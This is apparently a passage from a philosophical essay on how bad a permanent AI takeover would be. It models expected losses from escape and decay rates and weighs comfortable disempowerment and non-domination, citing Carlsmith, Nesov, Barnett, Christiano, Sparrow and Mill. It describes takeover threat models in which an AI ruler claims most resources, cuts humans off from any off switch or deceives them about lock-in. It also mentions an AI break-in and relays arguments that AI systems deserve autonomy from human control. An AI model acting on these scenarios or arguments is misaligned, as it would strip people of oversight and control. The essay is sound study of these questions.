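For this reason, we should average the losses rather than the rates. With *q* at 0.1 and *D* at 1 in 10,000, the loss is 90% if escape is impossible and 0.9% if the rate is 1%. These average about 45%. Putting the average rate of 0.5% into the formula instead gives a loss of less than 2%, which is far too optimistic.

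Uncertainty about how long the whole future will last has an even larger effect on the absolute loss. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *D* and *L* add up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 10% chance that they add up to 1 in 10 million. With *q* at 0.1, the loss is 900 years of freedom in the first case and nine million in the second, so the second case accounts for 99.9% of the expected loss. Tarsney finds the same pattern when he estimates the value of reducing extinction risk. A small probability that civilization will be very stable can dominate the result, and he worries that the conclusion may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous value. The 10% in this example is not tiny, but the second case would still account for about 91% of the expected loss if its probability were one in a thousand.

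### Why the attainable future shrinks

Decay rates from different causes add together, so the fastest one usually dominates.

One cause is the risk that humans die out while they wait. Ord puts the natural risk at 1 in 10,000 per century, or about 1 in a million a year. He puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, which would be about 1 in 550 a year if that level lasted. With *q* at 0.1 and an escape rate of 1 in 1,000, the loss is under 0.1% at the natural rate and 58% at the total rate. The natural rate is probably closer for people living under a competent system that aims to keep them alive, because most of the one in six comes from human activity and such a system could suppress much of that activity.

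But the formula can overstate the loss if the system would make people safer, because it uses the same outside risks whether or not people are free. Free humans who faced a one in six risk every century could expect to last about 550 years. If a ruling system protected them from everything except natural disasters, they could expect to last about a million years. If each of those years were worth a tenth of a free year, together they would be worth 100,000 free years, so on these assumptions the takeover would be a large gain.

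The weak point in this argument is the assumption that free humans would face the same danger forever. Many people who worry about existential risk think we live in a "time of perils" and that the danger will drop sharply if we get through it. Thorstad thinks this is probably false. He thinks the best argument for it is Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, in which a society grows richer, cares less about extra consumption and spends more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries underinvest in safety because each would rather leave the cost to others. A ruling system wouldn't have this second problem. So people who agree with Thorstad have some reason to think being ruled has a benefit, although a steady one-in-six risk for thousands of years is as speculative as a sharp drop.

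The ruling system's own consumption is another cause of decay. If it used 1% of the remaining resources each century, this would add about 1 in 10,000 a year to the decay rate. But it might take most of the resources almost immediately. MacAskill estimates, in Forethought's essay on path-dependence, that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could probably send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The craft could carry an AGI and robots that would build an industry on arrival. If a ruling system launched them in its first decades, humans who broke free on Earth a century later might find everything beyond the Solar System already claimed.

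The expansion of the universe also carries galaxies out of reach, but Tarsney notes that this becomes significant only over billions of years. If it reduced the attainable future by 1 in a billion each year and nothing else did, a 1 in a million chance of escape each year would be enough to keep the loss below 0.1%. So receding galaxies are a reason to hurry only if every faster cause of decay has been dealt with.

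### Tarsney's nullifying events

Tarsney mainly asks how long the effects of present actions last. Suppose someone tries to bring about a better state of the world, such as one in which an intelligent civilization still exists. Later, a negative event might destroy that state, or a positive event might bring it about even if the effort had failed. He calls both "exogenous nullifying events", because after the first one it no longer matters whether the effort succeeded. If these events happen at a combined rate *r*, the chance that the effort still makes a difference after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). In his "steady state" model, where civilization stays on Earth and each year has the same value, the improvement is worth about 1/*r* times its yearly benefit, as long as *r* isn't so low that the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable first.

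Preventing an AI takeover fits this scheme. Escape is a positive event, since humans would have regained control even without the prevention. Extinction is a negative event, and so is a successful takeover after people have prevented an earlier one. If the yearly escape rate is 1 in 1,000, the yearly extinction rate is 1 in 10,000, *q* is 0.1 and there are no further takeovers, prevention is worth 0.9 ÷ 0.0011, or about 820 years of freedom. This equals the loss calculated earlier, because the loss formula is a special case of Tarsney's model. If free humans also face a 1 in 1,000 chance of a takeover each year, prevention is worth only about 430 years.

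Tarsney is fairly confident that *r* is below 1 in 100 a year for the survival of civilization, but sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 1 in 10²⁰. He suspects that *r* is higher for reforms of institutions or values, because later generations can undo them or achieve them independently. A takeover that humans could easily reverse would resemble a failed reform in this respect, while one with an escape rate near zero would be about as persistent as extinction.

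Tarsney assumes a constant *r* partly for simplicity and partly to make his assumptions unfavorable to the view he is testing, that the far future should mainly determine what we do. A constant rate is cautious for his purpose because it makes the effects of an action fade, but a constant escape rate is optimistic because it guarantees that humans will get free if they survive long enough. He also assumes that the events don't depend on the choice he is evaluating, whereas a ruling system would try to lower the escape rate, and might try harder after each attempted revolt.

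### Where the model misleads

The loss formula assumes that freedom, once regained, is permanent. Let *R* be the yearly chance that free humans lose control again to a similar system. Compared with a future in which humans never lose control, the loss becomes

(1 − *q*) × (*D* + *R*) / (*D* + *R* + *L*),

so the risk of relapse counts just like extra decay. With *q* at 0.1, *L* at 1 in 1,000 and *D* at 1 in 10,000, a relapse rate of 1 in 1,000 raises the loss from 8% to 47%. A society that gets free without learning how to stay free has gained much less than the simple formula suggests.

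Escape can also be destructive. If humans could free themselves only through a war that destroyed half of the future's remaining value, the loss would be 54%, assuming the same rates and no relapse. Escape and decay may also share a cause, such as a disaster that harms both the system and its subjects, so a high escape rate would then partly be a sign of danger.

The model also assumes that the future shrinks by a constant proportion each year. If instead nothing is lost for 10,000 years and then everything is lost at once, an escape rate of 1 in 10,000 a year gives a loss of 33% rather than 45%, which isn't a huge difference. An early collapse changes the result far more. If the system claims nearly everything within a decade, even a 1% yearly chance of escape comes too late in about 90% of possible worlds.

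Growth can change the result in either direction. In Tarsney's other model, civilization expands through space as a sphere at a constant speed, so its value grows roughly with the cube of time. Suppose outside extinction risk is the only cause of decay and the escape rate equals it. If the ruling system settled space and humans inherited everything when they escaped, the loss would be about 6%, because most of the value would come late. If humans could begin settling space only after escaping, the loss would be about 50%. So a system that builds something humans could one day take over does much less damage than one that keeps them on Earth, even if it rules for just as long.

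Finally, an expected loss that is small for humanity as a whole can be very large for the people who live through the subordination. At an escape rate of 1 in 1,000 per year, humans wait a thousand years on average, or about forty generations. Someone with fifty years left to live at the takeover has only a 5% chance of seeing the end of it. The loss is only 8% because the formula compares those generations with an expected 10,000 years of freedom. The formula also counts every year of subordination as equally bad, from the first to the millionth, and adds no extra loss for the futures in which humans never regain their freedom.

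## Whether a comfortable disempowerment would be bad

Every loss formula so far depends on *q*, the value of a future under the ruling system as a share of the value of a free one. Almost everyone would put *q* near or below zero if people are hungry and work under threat, but opinions range from almost zero to about 1 if people are healthy, safe and free to spend their days as they like.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the case for worrying about AI into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true. The first five lead from the development of strategically capable AI systems to the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans by 2070, and their probabilities multiply to about 5.4%. The sixth premise is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives it 95%, which leaves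 an overall probability of about 5.1%. (By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.)

Carlsmith gives 95% to the step from lost control to a ruined future, so it hardly lowers his overall probability. He admits that he hadn't thought about this premise very much, and giving it 50% instead would lower the overall probability to 2.7%. The 95% also covers miserable and comfortable worlds together, so we can't tell from it how confident he would be that a comfortable world would count as ruined.

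### The argument without suffering

An argument that a comfortable world would still be a catastrophe could go like this:

1. Most of the value that the future could hold requires far more matter and energy than it takes to keep humans comfortable.
2. A ruling system that kept humans comfortable would use almost everything else for its own projects.
3. Those projects would be worth little compared with what free humans would have done.
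4. Humans would never get the resources back.

If all four premises are true, the takeover destroys most of the future's value even if nobody ever suffers.

Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, gives reasons for the first two. He thinks a comfortable but powerless future is likely if companies build AGI soon. A superintelligent system would have all the technology it wanted, so its only long-run limits would be matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. Once it had set aside some resources for humans, it could use those resources about as well as physics allows.

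A superintelligent system would also gain nothing from making people miserable. Farm animals suffer because people profit from their bodies, and conquerors exploited the conquered for their labor, but a superintelligent system would need neither from humans. A very slight concern for human welfare might therefore be enough for it to treat people well. Nesov compares this to how people would probably feel about an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses. They wouldn't want it to die out or suffer if protecting it was completely safe and took almost no resources. An AI system might pick up a similar attitude from the human writing it learns from, or from a partly successful attempt to give it good values.

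Humans would lack room to grow. Nesov cites an estimate that about four billion galaxies are within reach, and humans would get a tiny part of them. A given amount of matter allows only so much computation, so nobody living on the human share could ever become a mind as powerful as the ruling system. The small share would also limit how long people and their civilization could last in the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere.

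In the comments on his essay, Nesov puts extinction at about 20%, a future in which humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe at 2%, and a future that seriously distorts what people would have wanted at 1%. That leaves about 77% for comfortable disempowerment. These are quick guesses, and other commenters thought he was too optimistic about how kind the system would be.

One critic used an analogy from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a system surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to light the Earth would take a share of its resources comparable to a couple of dollars out of a billionaire's wealth. But billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who wants them. Nesov replied that humanity as a whole is a much more conspicuous cause than any one person. Another commenter pointed out that people do spend something on endangered species,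 and that a similar fraction of an AI system's resources would be enough to preserve humans. The critic answered that humans wouldn't get to choose how the system preserved them, and that it might store them as brain scans.

The argument's first premise is also open to doubt. Bostrom's figures of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth and 10⁵² in space make Earth's share about one part in 10³⁶, but how small that share is matters only if value keeps growing with the number of good lives. Someone who thinks a billion good years on Earth would achieve most of what is worth achieving can accept all of Nesov's predictions and still value the comfortable world at 40 or 80 out of 100.

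### Comfort is cheap and control is not

A large galaxy has roughly 100 billion stars, so four billion such galaxies contain about 4 × 10²⁰. A ruling system that gave humans one star would give up about one part in 4 × 10²⁰ of what it could otherwise use. If it gave them control of civilization, it could lose nearly everything, because free humans might want the resources for their own purposes.

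Suppose we measure the system's concern for humans by the share of its own projects that it would give up for them. It would keep them comfortable if it was willing to give up one part in 4 × 10²⁰, but it would release them only if it was willing to give up most of its projects. Any level of concern in between, whether one part in a trillion or one part in ten, would produce comfort without release. One commenter called Nesov's outcome a fragile equilibrium, arguing that slightly less concern would mean extinction and slightly more would mean real power-sharing. The danger of extinction is real, but power-sharing would require far more than a slight increase in concern.

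People living well under such a system might see its kindness as a sign that it would free them if they asked. The sign would be weak, because a system could be kind to them using almost none of its resources. Even if every future in Nesov's 2% came about because a system chose to share power, comfort without control would still be almost 40 times as likely as those futures.

An AI system that wanted little for itself could leave more for humans. One commenter asks why an intelligent system should be greedy, since many human traditions value restraint. Another replies that restrained AI systems would lose out to expansionist ones unless somebody enforced restraint. A ruling system with no rivals wouldn't face that pressure, but its goals still might not be modest.

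The system might also keep the galaxies and give humans back the Earth. It would give up few resources, but it would have to rely on people not to build a rival superintelligence. Regaining the Earth wouldn't be a recovery if most of the future's value lay beyond it.

Keeping humans harmless could make escape even less likely. Nesov suggests they might have no direct access to the physical world, perhaps because they live as software on computers the system runs. Such people could have wonderful lives, but they couldn't build a weapon or reach an off switch. Unless the system released them or broke down, their escape rate would be close to zero.

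A system could also care about humanity without caring much about the people now alive. The expansion of the universe gives it a reason to hurry, so it might want to turn Earth into machinery at once. Nesov concedes that a stingy enough system could let billions of people die, leaving no one alive, and recreate humanity later from genetic data and the contents of the internet.

### What the ruling system would do with the rest

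Whether a small human share is a catastrophe depends on what happens to the rest. Carlsmith considers whether very intelligent minds would converge on similar goals, and doubts that they would do so because those goals are morally right. If you program an AI system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that it should be winning, or helping the poor. Minds might also converge because cooperation pays, but a system much more powerful than humans would have little need to cooperate with them. He leaves open whether the future might be good for other reasons, for example if the system were conscious, felt pleasure, satisfied its own preferences or partly shared human values.

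In Greaves's view, humans are special because they have a great capacity for well-being and are intelligent enough to raise living standards and perhaps settle space, not because they belong to the species *Homo sapiens*. She therefore thinks sentient and intelligent successors could replace humans without this being a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. If even replacement can be acceptable, an impartial observer should object less to a future in which the successors flourish and humans live comfortably beside them.

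In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett goes further than Greaves and argues that AI systems with goals of their own could well be conscious. Consciousness seems to have arisen separately in octopuses and humans, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm more than 530 million years ago. This is some evidence that consciousness isn't a rare accident, though both are animals with brains, and software may be different. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by kinds of information processing that computers could also do.

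Barnett also argues that strange goals needn't make a life worthless. A person can get satisfaction from buying a luxury watch, even though watches have no moral importance, and an AI might get the same from making paperclips. He adds that free humans might not do much for total welfare. Most would spend their wealth on themselves, many would rather leave nature alone than fill it with happy beings, and when people create other conscious creatures, it is mostly to use them, for example as meat. He concludes that, for someone who wants as much happiness as possible, making AI share human preferences is plausibly about neutral.

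One commenter on Barnett's essay objects that most value would come from people who deliberately try to create it, not from happiness that arises as a by-product. Suppose a unit of computing power produces 1 point of value as a by-product and 100 when used to create the best possible lives. If free humans devote 5% of their resources to creating such lives, they average 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95 points per unit. A ruling system that devotes nothing to this averages 1, so *q* is about 0.17. If the system also devotes 5%, *q* is 1. The selfishness of most humans therefore matters less than whether humans or the system would have the larger altruistic minority.

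The commenter expects thoughtful humans to converge on something like his own values after long reflection, but expects less convergence from AI systems. Barnett answers that an AI that makes itself extremely happy for selfish reasons creates as much value as one that does the same for others. The commenter replies that beings who care only about themselves have no reason to create more beings, so ten billion selfish humans would use the universe very inefficiently, and selfish AI systems might too.

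Another commenter gives a simple model with a million possible sets of values, all using human moral concepts, one of which is yours. Humans hold a random selection of these, except that yours must be included because you exist. AI systems hold another random selection. If each group holds a thousand sets and gives them equal weight, yours gets a thousandth of the resources under human control. Under AI control, your values have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being included, so their expected share is a millionth. Human control gives your values a thousand times the expected share in this example, but this assumes the two selections are independent. AI systems learn from human writing, and if they copied the human selection exactly, the advantage would disappear.

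AI suffering could also make the future worse. If pain were an effective way to steer AI workers, a system indifferent to suffering might create enormous numbers of workers that felt pain. In that case, *q* could be negative even if every human were comfortable.

### Christiano's good successors

Paul Christiano stresses that whether an AI deserves sympathy is a different question from whether we should welcome what it does with the universe. A conscious AI could deserve good treatment and still turn the galaxies into something worthless. In a passage Barnett quotes, Christiano says people who welcome whatever AI does tend to compare it to our children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximizing some strange equivalent of profit.

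Christiano still thinks some AI systems that don't share our preferences would be *good successors*. He would rather give such a system control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that does what people want. If extinction is worth 0 and an AI that does what people want is worth 100, he must value a good successor at 90 or more. His example is a civilization that evolves on a simulated Earth and then takes over from us. He doubts that its moral value would depend on small details, such as whether its planet was 10% smaller than ours. But nobody builds AI this way, so the example shows only that good successors are possible.

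Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing by its own standards would recover 25% of the value lost by building it, but he thought further reflection might change his estimate to 0% or to more than 90%.

These estimates also affect how much a chance of escape is worth. If *q* is 0.25, a 1% chance of an escape that restores everything adds 0.75 points to a future worth 25. If *q* is 0.9, it adds only 0.1 points. If the system would use the universe better than free humans would, an escape that gave humans the resources back would be a loss. So anyone who thinks the ruling system would create a valuable civilization should be less worried about its rule being permanent.

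Christiano strongly prefers an AI that does what people want, even over one that would probably be a good successor to humanity. Humans who keep control can think longer about what to do with the universe, and could still decide to hand it over to such a successor.

### The peaceful decline of a ruling class

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questions the common assumption in AI risk discussions that the primary goal should be to prevent human disempowerment. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he calls the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

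In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he compares humans to the aristocrats who lost influence during the industrial revolution. Few people regret that change. The economy grew, so individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, and most other people gained a great deal. If AI systems gained power peacefully and traded with humans, both could become better off. Humans could live off their land and investments, as retirees do, and the law could protect them. Any individual today is far weaker than everyone else combined, but few people live in fear of the rest of society.

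Other commenters asked why a superintelligent system would obey such laws, since chimpanzees and dolphins could never have made humans obey theirs. They also asked whether humans could keep their property if AI systems were better at investing. If humans started with half of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 2% a year while AI wealth grew by 5%, they would have about 5% of the total after a century.

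David Duvenaud, in an interview with Wiblin, also brings up the English aristocracy, but to answer the suggestion that owning the AI systems would protect humans. The aristocrats owned all the land before the industrial revolution, and they still lost their dominance.

The comparison shows that a group can lose power without losing its prosperity, and that this can be good overall. But the aristocrats' decline differs from rule by a superintelligent system in two ways. We know that the farmworkers and factory workers who gained from the decline could feel and think, but we don't know whether AI systems can. The aristocrats' descendants also became citizens who could vote, start companies and run for office like anyone else, while humans under a ruling system would have no such role in deciding the course of civilization. The analogy fits a mixed society of humans and AI systems much better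 than a takeover.

Human control could also harm AI systems. Bradley and Saad (2024) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if we create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it would be extremely hard both to keep them from threatening humanity and to avoid mistreating them. A free human civilization that relied on trillions of unhappy AI workers could be worse than a world in which humans live comfortably under AI rule.

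### Choosing to hand over power

Carlsmith doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule over AI systems, and he thinks sharing power with them may ultimately be right. But he thinks humans should choose this deliberately, once they understand what is at stake, rather than have it forced on them by systems they failed to control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. It argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to an AI that shared their values could be a grave mistake.

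Forethought discusses one possible deal, in which current human values would govern the surrounding region of space and AI systems would use distant regions to create as much value as possible. Humans would end up with a small share of the universe, much as in Nesov's prediction. But they would have agreed to it, and the rest would go to something worthwhile. If such a deal would be a good outcome, then what makes Nesov's world a catastrophe can't simply be that humans own so little of it. The problem must be what the system does with the rest, or the fact that nobody consented. (Whether ruling people without their consent wrongs them, however well they live, is a question apart from welfare.)

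### Rule by a few humans

Stopping an AI takeover wouldn't guarantee that humanity as a whole kept control, because a person or small group could use AI to take over instead. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that this could be the worse outcome. Evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness, while developers can reward AI systems for kindness and honesty and monitor their behavior and even their thoughts. He therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

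But a person or AI system that seized the world wouldn't be average. If an AI did, its training must have failed in some way, and since its values are harder to predict than a person's, they could be very bad. Davidson thinks a takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the system accept human authority, and be weaker evidence that its other goals were bad. A person who seized the world would probably be unusually ruthless, and might also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely for an AI. But a dictator with total security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to hurt anyone.

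Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, but he mentions a serious weakness in his argument. Developers increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks, such as programming problems, which reward success rather than kindness. Systems trained mostly this way might use the universe for something almost worthless to humans. His favorable description of current models also predates the break-in at Hugging Face, which is the kind of behavior one would expect if training had rewarded success too much.

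If he is right, the usual comparison between AI rule and freedom exaggerates the loss. Suppose that without an AI takeover there is a 70% chance of a free future worth 100 and a 30% chance of a human dictatorship worth 10, for an expected value of 73. If life under AI rule is worth 25, a takeover destroys 66% of that expected value, compared with 75% if freedom were certain. The loss is still large because, even with a substantial risk of dictatorship, humans would have a good chance of a much better future without the takeover.

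### Three ways of judging the same world

If the goal is the greatest total welfare, human comfort matters very little, because humans would be a tiny part of the future. Total welfare would depend almost entirely on whether the system fills the rest of the future with happy beings, suffering beings or none. The most comfortable world for humans could therefore be nearly the best possible future or one of the worst. Greaves notes that views which give strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to count human extinction as bad. On such views, the chance that the system would create suffering workers matters especially.

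If we care only about people now alive, comfortable disempowerment may be a small loss or even an improvement on their present lives. They might get cures for their diseases and much longer lives, and hardly any of them expect to take part in settling other galaxies. Counting only their interests, Barnett thinks delaying advanced AI is probably harmful unless the risk of extinction, or something similarly bad, is above about one in three. He relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which large gains in consumption can justify a one-in-three risk. The justifiable risk is much lower if people value extra wealth less as they get richer, unless AI also extends their lives. Much longer lives could make permanence matter to people now alive, since some of them might still be disempowered thousands of years later. Otherwise, only an escape within the next few decades would help them.

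Special concern for humanity can mean caring about its survival alone or also about what it achieves and whether it governs itself. Barnett describes the view that the species' survival matters most, and rejects it as a prejudice in favor of our own species. Comfortable disempowerment satisfies this view almost completely, and a competent ruler might keep humans alive longer than they would survive by themselves. But many people who care about humanity also want it to grow, make discoveries and decide its own future. For them, the comfortable world is a great loss even if the AI's own civilization is magnificent, and a chance of escape remains valuable as long as there is something left to regain.

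The table compares the three views, using the more demanding version of concern for humanity.

| What happens | Total welfare | People now alive | Special concern for humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans live comfortably, and nothing else in the universe can feel | Enormous loss | Small loss or a gain | Great loss, though humanity survives |
| Humans live comfortably, and the system creates vast numbers of happy AIs | Small loss or a gain | Small loss or a gain | Great loss, though humanity survives |
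| Humans live comfortably, and the system creates vast numbers of suffering AIs | Possibly worse than extinction | Small loss or a gain | Great loss, though humanity survives |
| Everyone dies, and vast numbers of happy AIs replace them | Small loss or a gain | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Everyone dies, and the system later recreates a comfortable humanity | Depends on its other projects | Catastrophe | Great loss, though humanity returns |

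## Whether permanence is bad for more than its length

Imagine two worlds, each governed by a ruling system for ten thousand years, until humanity dies out. Both systems keep people healthy, prosperous and free to spend their days as they like, and every person in the first world has a counterpart in the second whose life goes exactly as well. But people in the first world have a switch that dismisses the system. They can use it by majority vote, and the system couldn't stop them, but nobody ever calls the vote. People in the second world have no switch and no other way to end the system's rule.

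If only welfare over time counts, these two worlds are equally good. Before the ten thousand years begin, the first is the safer choice, because people could use the switch if the system began to treat them cruelly. But in this example it never does, and many people would still feel that the second world is worse.

Anyone who objects that people in the first world aren't disempowered, because a majority could take back every decision tomorrow, has already accepted that the switch matters even if nobody uses it.

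Subordination is permanent in both worlds but irreversible only in the second. Comparing them therefore tests whether irreversibility is bad in itself, apart from how long people are subordinate and how well they live.

### The kindly master

The best-developed case for preferring the first world comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. In an interview with Persuasion, Philip Pettit, its leading contemporary defender, traces the idea to ancient Rome, where having a *dominus*, or master, made a person unfree even if the master was kind.

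Suppose a kindly master never whips his slave and rarely gives him an order. If freedom just means that nobody interferes with you, this slave is almost free, and he could become freer by learning to flatter his master, who would then interfere less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* reports that many people find such conclusions hard to believe. It also gives the example of a colony that its imperial rulers mostly ignore. If the colonists rebel and win, and their new government passes more laws than the empire did, then by this definition independence has made them less free.

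Pettit instead defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. On this view, a slave is unfree because his master could interfere, whether or not he does.

"Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled, not random. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight without dominating her, because he is following her instructions and she can have the keys back tomorrow. People in the first world are in much the same position as Andrea. People in the second world are in the position she would be in if Bob kept the keys forever.

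Some republicans define arbitrary power differently. For them, power isn't arbitrary if rules, procedures or goals that everyone knows about reliably control it. On that definition, a system that nobody could remove might still not dominate anyone, provided its goals were public and couldn't change. Republicans could therefore disagree about the second world.

### Living as a pet

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers took control and we were lucky, they might keep us as pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's account to argue that this would be a disaster even if the computers were kind, because a pet that is free to roam the house can do so only as long as its owner allows it.

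Sparrow considers several ways a friendly system might avoid dominating people. It might interfere only when this was good for them, but it would then be a benevolent dictator, and he thinks such power is compatible with freedom only if people could resist it. It might instead ask people what they wanted and do it. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks a government that respects freedom must also be one that citizens can stop if its reasons don't convince them, ultimately by overthrowing it. A superintelligent system could presumably defeat any attempt to overthrow it.

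Sparrow argues that even if somebody could guarantee that the system would never turn against humans, they would remain subject to its will, because it could still harm them if it wanted to. Humans would be free only if the system *could not* act against their interests, perhaps because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. He doubts that anyone could build such a system, and he points out that making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake it had made about people's interests.

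This matters for the switch in the first world, which has to work even against the system's preferences. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares such a system to an independent central bank. Legislators can and occasionally do change a central bank's mandate, which is partly why its independence doesn't amount to domination. But a formal right to override a superintelligent system would be worth little if humans couldn't use it in practice.

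On Sparrow's view, people in the first world are no freer than people in the second if the system could disable the switch but never would. Nor are people freer under a system that would release them if they asked. The formula for expected loss depends only on how likely escape is each year, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of release counts the same as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful revolt. For Sparrow, people are less dominated while the system rules if they have the power to end its rule themselves, but not if the system is merely willing to end it.

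### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

A takeover happens without anyone's permission, but people could also hand over power voluntarily. This raises the question of whether they could do so irrevocably without wronging anyone. John Stuart Mill discusses a similar question in *On Liberty* (1859).

Mill generally wants to let people make their own choices, including bad ones, as long as they harm nobody else. Yet he agrees that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He argues that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free". His reason for leaving a person's choices alone is respect for that person's liberty, and this choice gives up all future use of it.

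He also argues that when people voluntarily stay in a situation, we can presume they find it at least bearable. A slave's staying doesn't support that presumption, because he can't leave, even if he agreed to slavery at the start. If his contract had let him leave every January, his staying would be some evidence that he found slavery bearable.

Both arguments depend on the contract being irrevocable. Mill says that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any contract that isn't about money. But irrevocability may not have been his whole objection, because in his letters he also condemned voluntary "coolie" labor contracts as a form of slavery, and these usually ran for a fixed number of years.

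In the first world, people could have dismissed the system at any time for ten thousand years and never did, which is good evidence that most of them accepted it. In the second, the same contented behavior is much weaker evidence of acceptance, because people who disliked the system's rule would have had to live under it anyway. An opinion poll might help, but only if people were frank with a ruler they couldn't remove.

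### Consent on behalf of later generations

Mill's case against irrevocable contracts seems stronger here than in his own example of a man who sells himself into slavery, because that man at least made one free choice. If a generation is 25 years, ten thousand years is 400 generations, and when the first gives power away irrevocably, the other 399 have no choice. Mill also says that a person shouldn't be free to do as he likes in acting for another "under the pretext that ...". He has parents and husbands in mind, but the principle also fits a generation that decides who will govern its great-grandchildren.

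One reply is that every generation binds later ones. People burn oil, drive species to extinction and choose where to build cities, and their descendants can't reverse any of it. Refusing to hand power to an AI system could bind them too. If the system would have prevented a war that wipes out humanity, the people who turned it down also made an irreversible decision for everyone who might have lived later.

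Mill accepts that people must continually agree to some limits on their freedom. A generation that burns all the oil leaves its descendants poorer, but they can still decide what to do about it. Handing power to a system that nobody can remove settles who will make nearly all later decisions. These cases differ in degree, and a constitution that is almost impossible to amend would fall between them, but the difference is very large.

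Later generations under benevolent AI rule also couldn't complain that their lives were bad. Mill thinks it is a crime to bring a child into the world without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence", and these generations would easily have those chances. They could complain only that they had no say. Most might never do so if they had grown up happy and knew nothing else, but by Mill's reasoning their silence wouldn't amount to consent.

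Renewable consent would answer most of these objections. Mill quotes Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts involving personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. Each generation could similarly vote on whether to keep the system for another 25 years. About 400 votes would replace the single decision, and each generation would at least choose for itself. But this works only if the system gives up power after losing a vote. If it could refuse, Sparrow's objection would still apply.

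### Whether hope helps

People in the first world know that they could be free, and those in the second may know that they can't. Some judges have treated the loss of such hope as a serious wrong. The European Court of Human Rights' *Whole life orders should include the possibility of review* (2013) describes the case of three prisoners in the United Kingdom serving life sentences with no hope of release. The judges held, by 16 votes to one, that this violated the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment, though they stressed that the prisoners shouldn't expect to be released soon. A prisoner with no chance of review therefore suffers a violation that a prisoner whose sentence is reviewed does not, even if both die in prison after the same number of years.

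One of the judges, Ann Power-Forde, described the decision as providing a "right to hope", according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *European Court of Human Rights rules that irreducible life sentences violate human dignity*. The dissenter, Mark Villiger, rejected the majority's view that the problem could already exist on the day of sentencing. By similar reasoning, one could say that nothing is wrong in the second world until people have a reason to dismiss the system and find that they can't, which never happens in the example.

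Hope doesn't always make people happier, however. *Happily hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed patients for six months after a colostomy, an operation after which the bowel empties into an external pouch. Some patients expected surgeons to reverse the operation within months, while others knew it was permanent. The researchers predicted that the patients with permanent colostomies would adapt better, and they did. One of the researchers, Peter Ubel, told Time magazine that hope "has a dark side" because it can make people put off getting on with their lives. The study had only 45 patients, and they weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

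*Hope and the Life Course*, by contrast, describes hope as a psychological buffer. It uses data from 25,000 adults to compare how satisfied people with high and low levels of hope are after bad events in their lives. The two findings are compatible, because being hopeful in general differs from waiting for one particular change. Someone could be resigned to the system's rule and still look forward to her daughter's wedding. Neither study involved people waiting for something that might take a thousand years, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger under a ruling system.

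Any effect hope has on happiness comes from what people believe. The dictatorship in Greaves's Secret lock-in case is unbreakable, but its subjects don't know this, so they could enjoy all the benefits of hope until humanity ends. A ruler that cared only about welfare might pretend that people could dismiss it. If hope instead made people less happy, as in the colostomy result, the same ruler might hide a real way to dismiss it. People who object to both deceptions must value something besides how happy the subjects feel, though it could be knowing the truth rather than being free.

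False beliefs also affect what people do. People who wrongly think they can win may die in hopeless revolts, while false despair, such as a forged proof of lock-in would cause, can lead people to give up a real chance of escape. Suppose that chance is 10%, a free future is worth 100 and life under the system is worth 40. Giving up then lowers the expected value from 46 to 40. Even if false despair made everyone content enough to raise the value of life under the system to 42, they would still be worse off in expectation.

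### Does non-domination matter only for its effects?

Critics since William Paley in 1785 have said that "non-domination" is just an obscure name for being secure against interference. In their view, slavery is terrible because masters usually do interfere, and even a kind master may die or lose his temper. Some of what Sparrow describes fits this explanation. He expects people to pander to a powerful system, as cats and dogs do to their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react. These are losses of welfare, and we have assumed that people in the second world suffer no more of them than people in the first.

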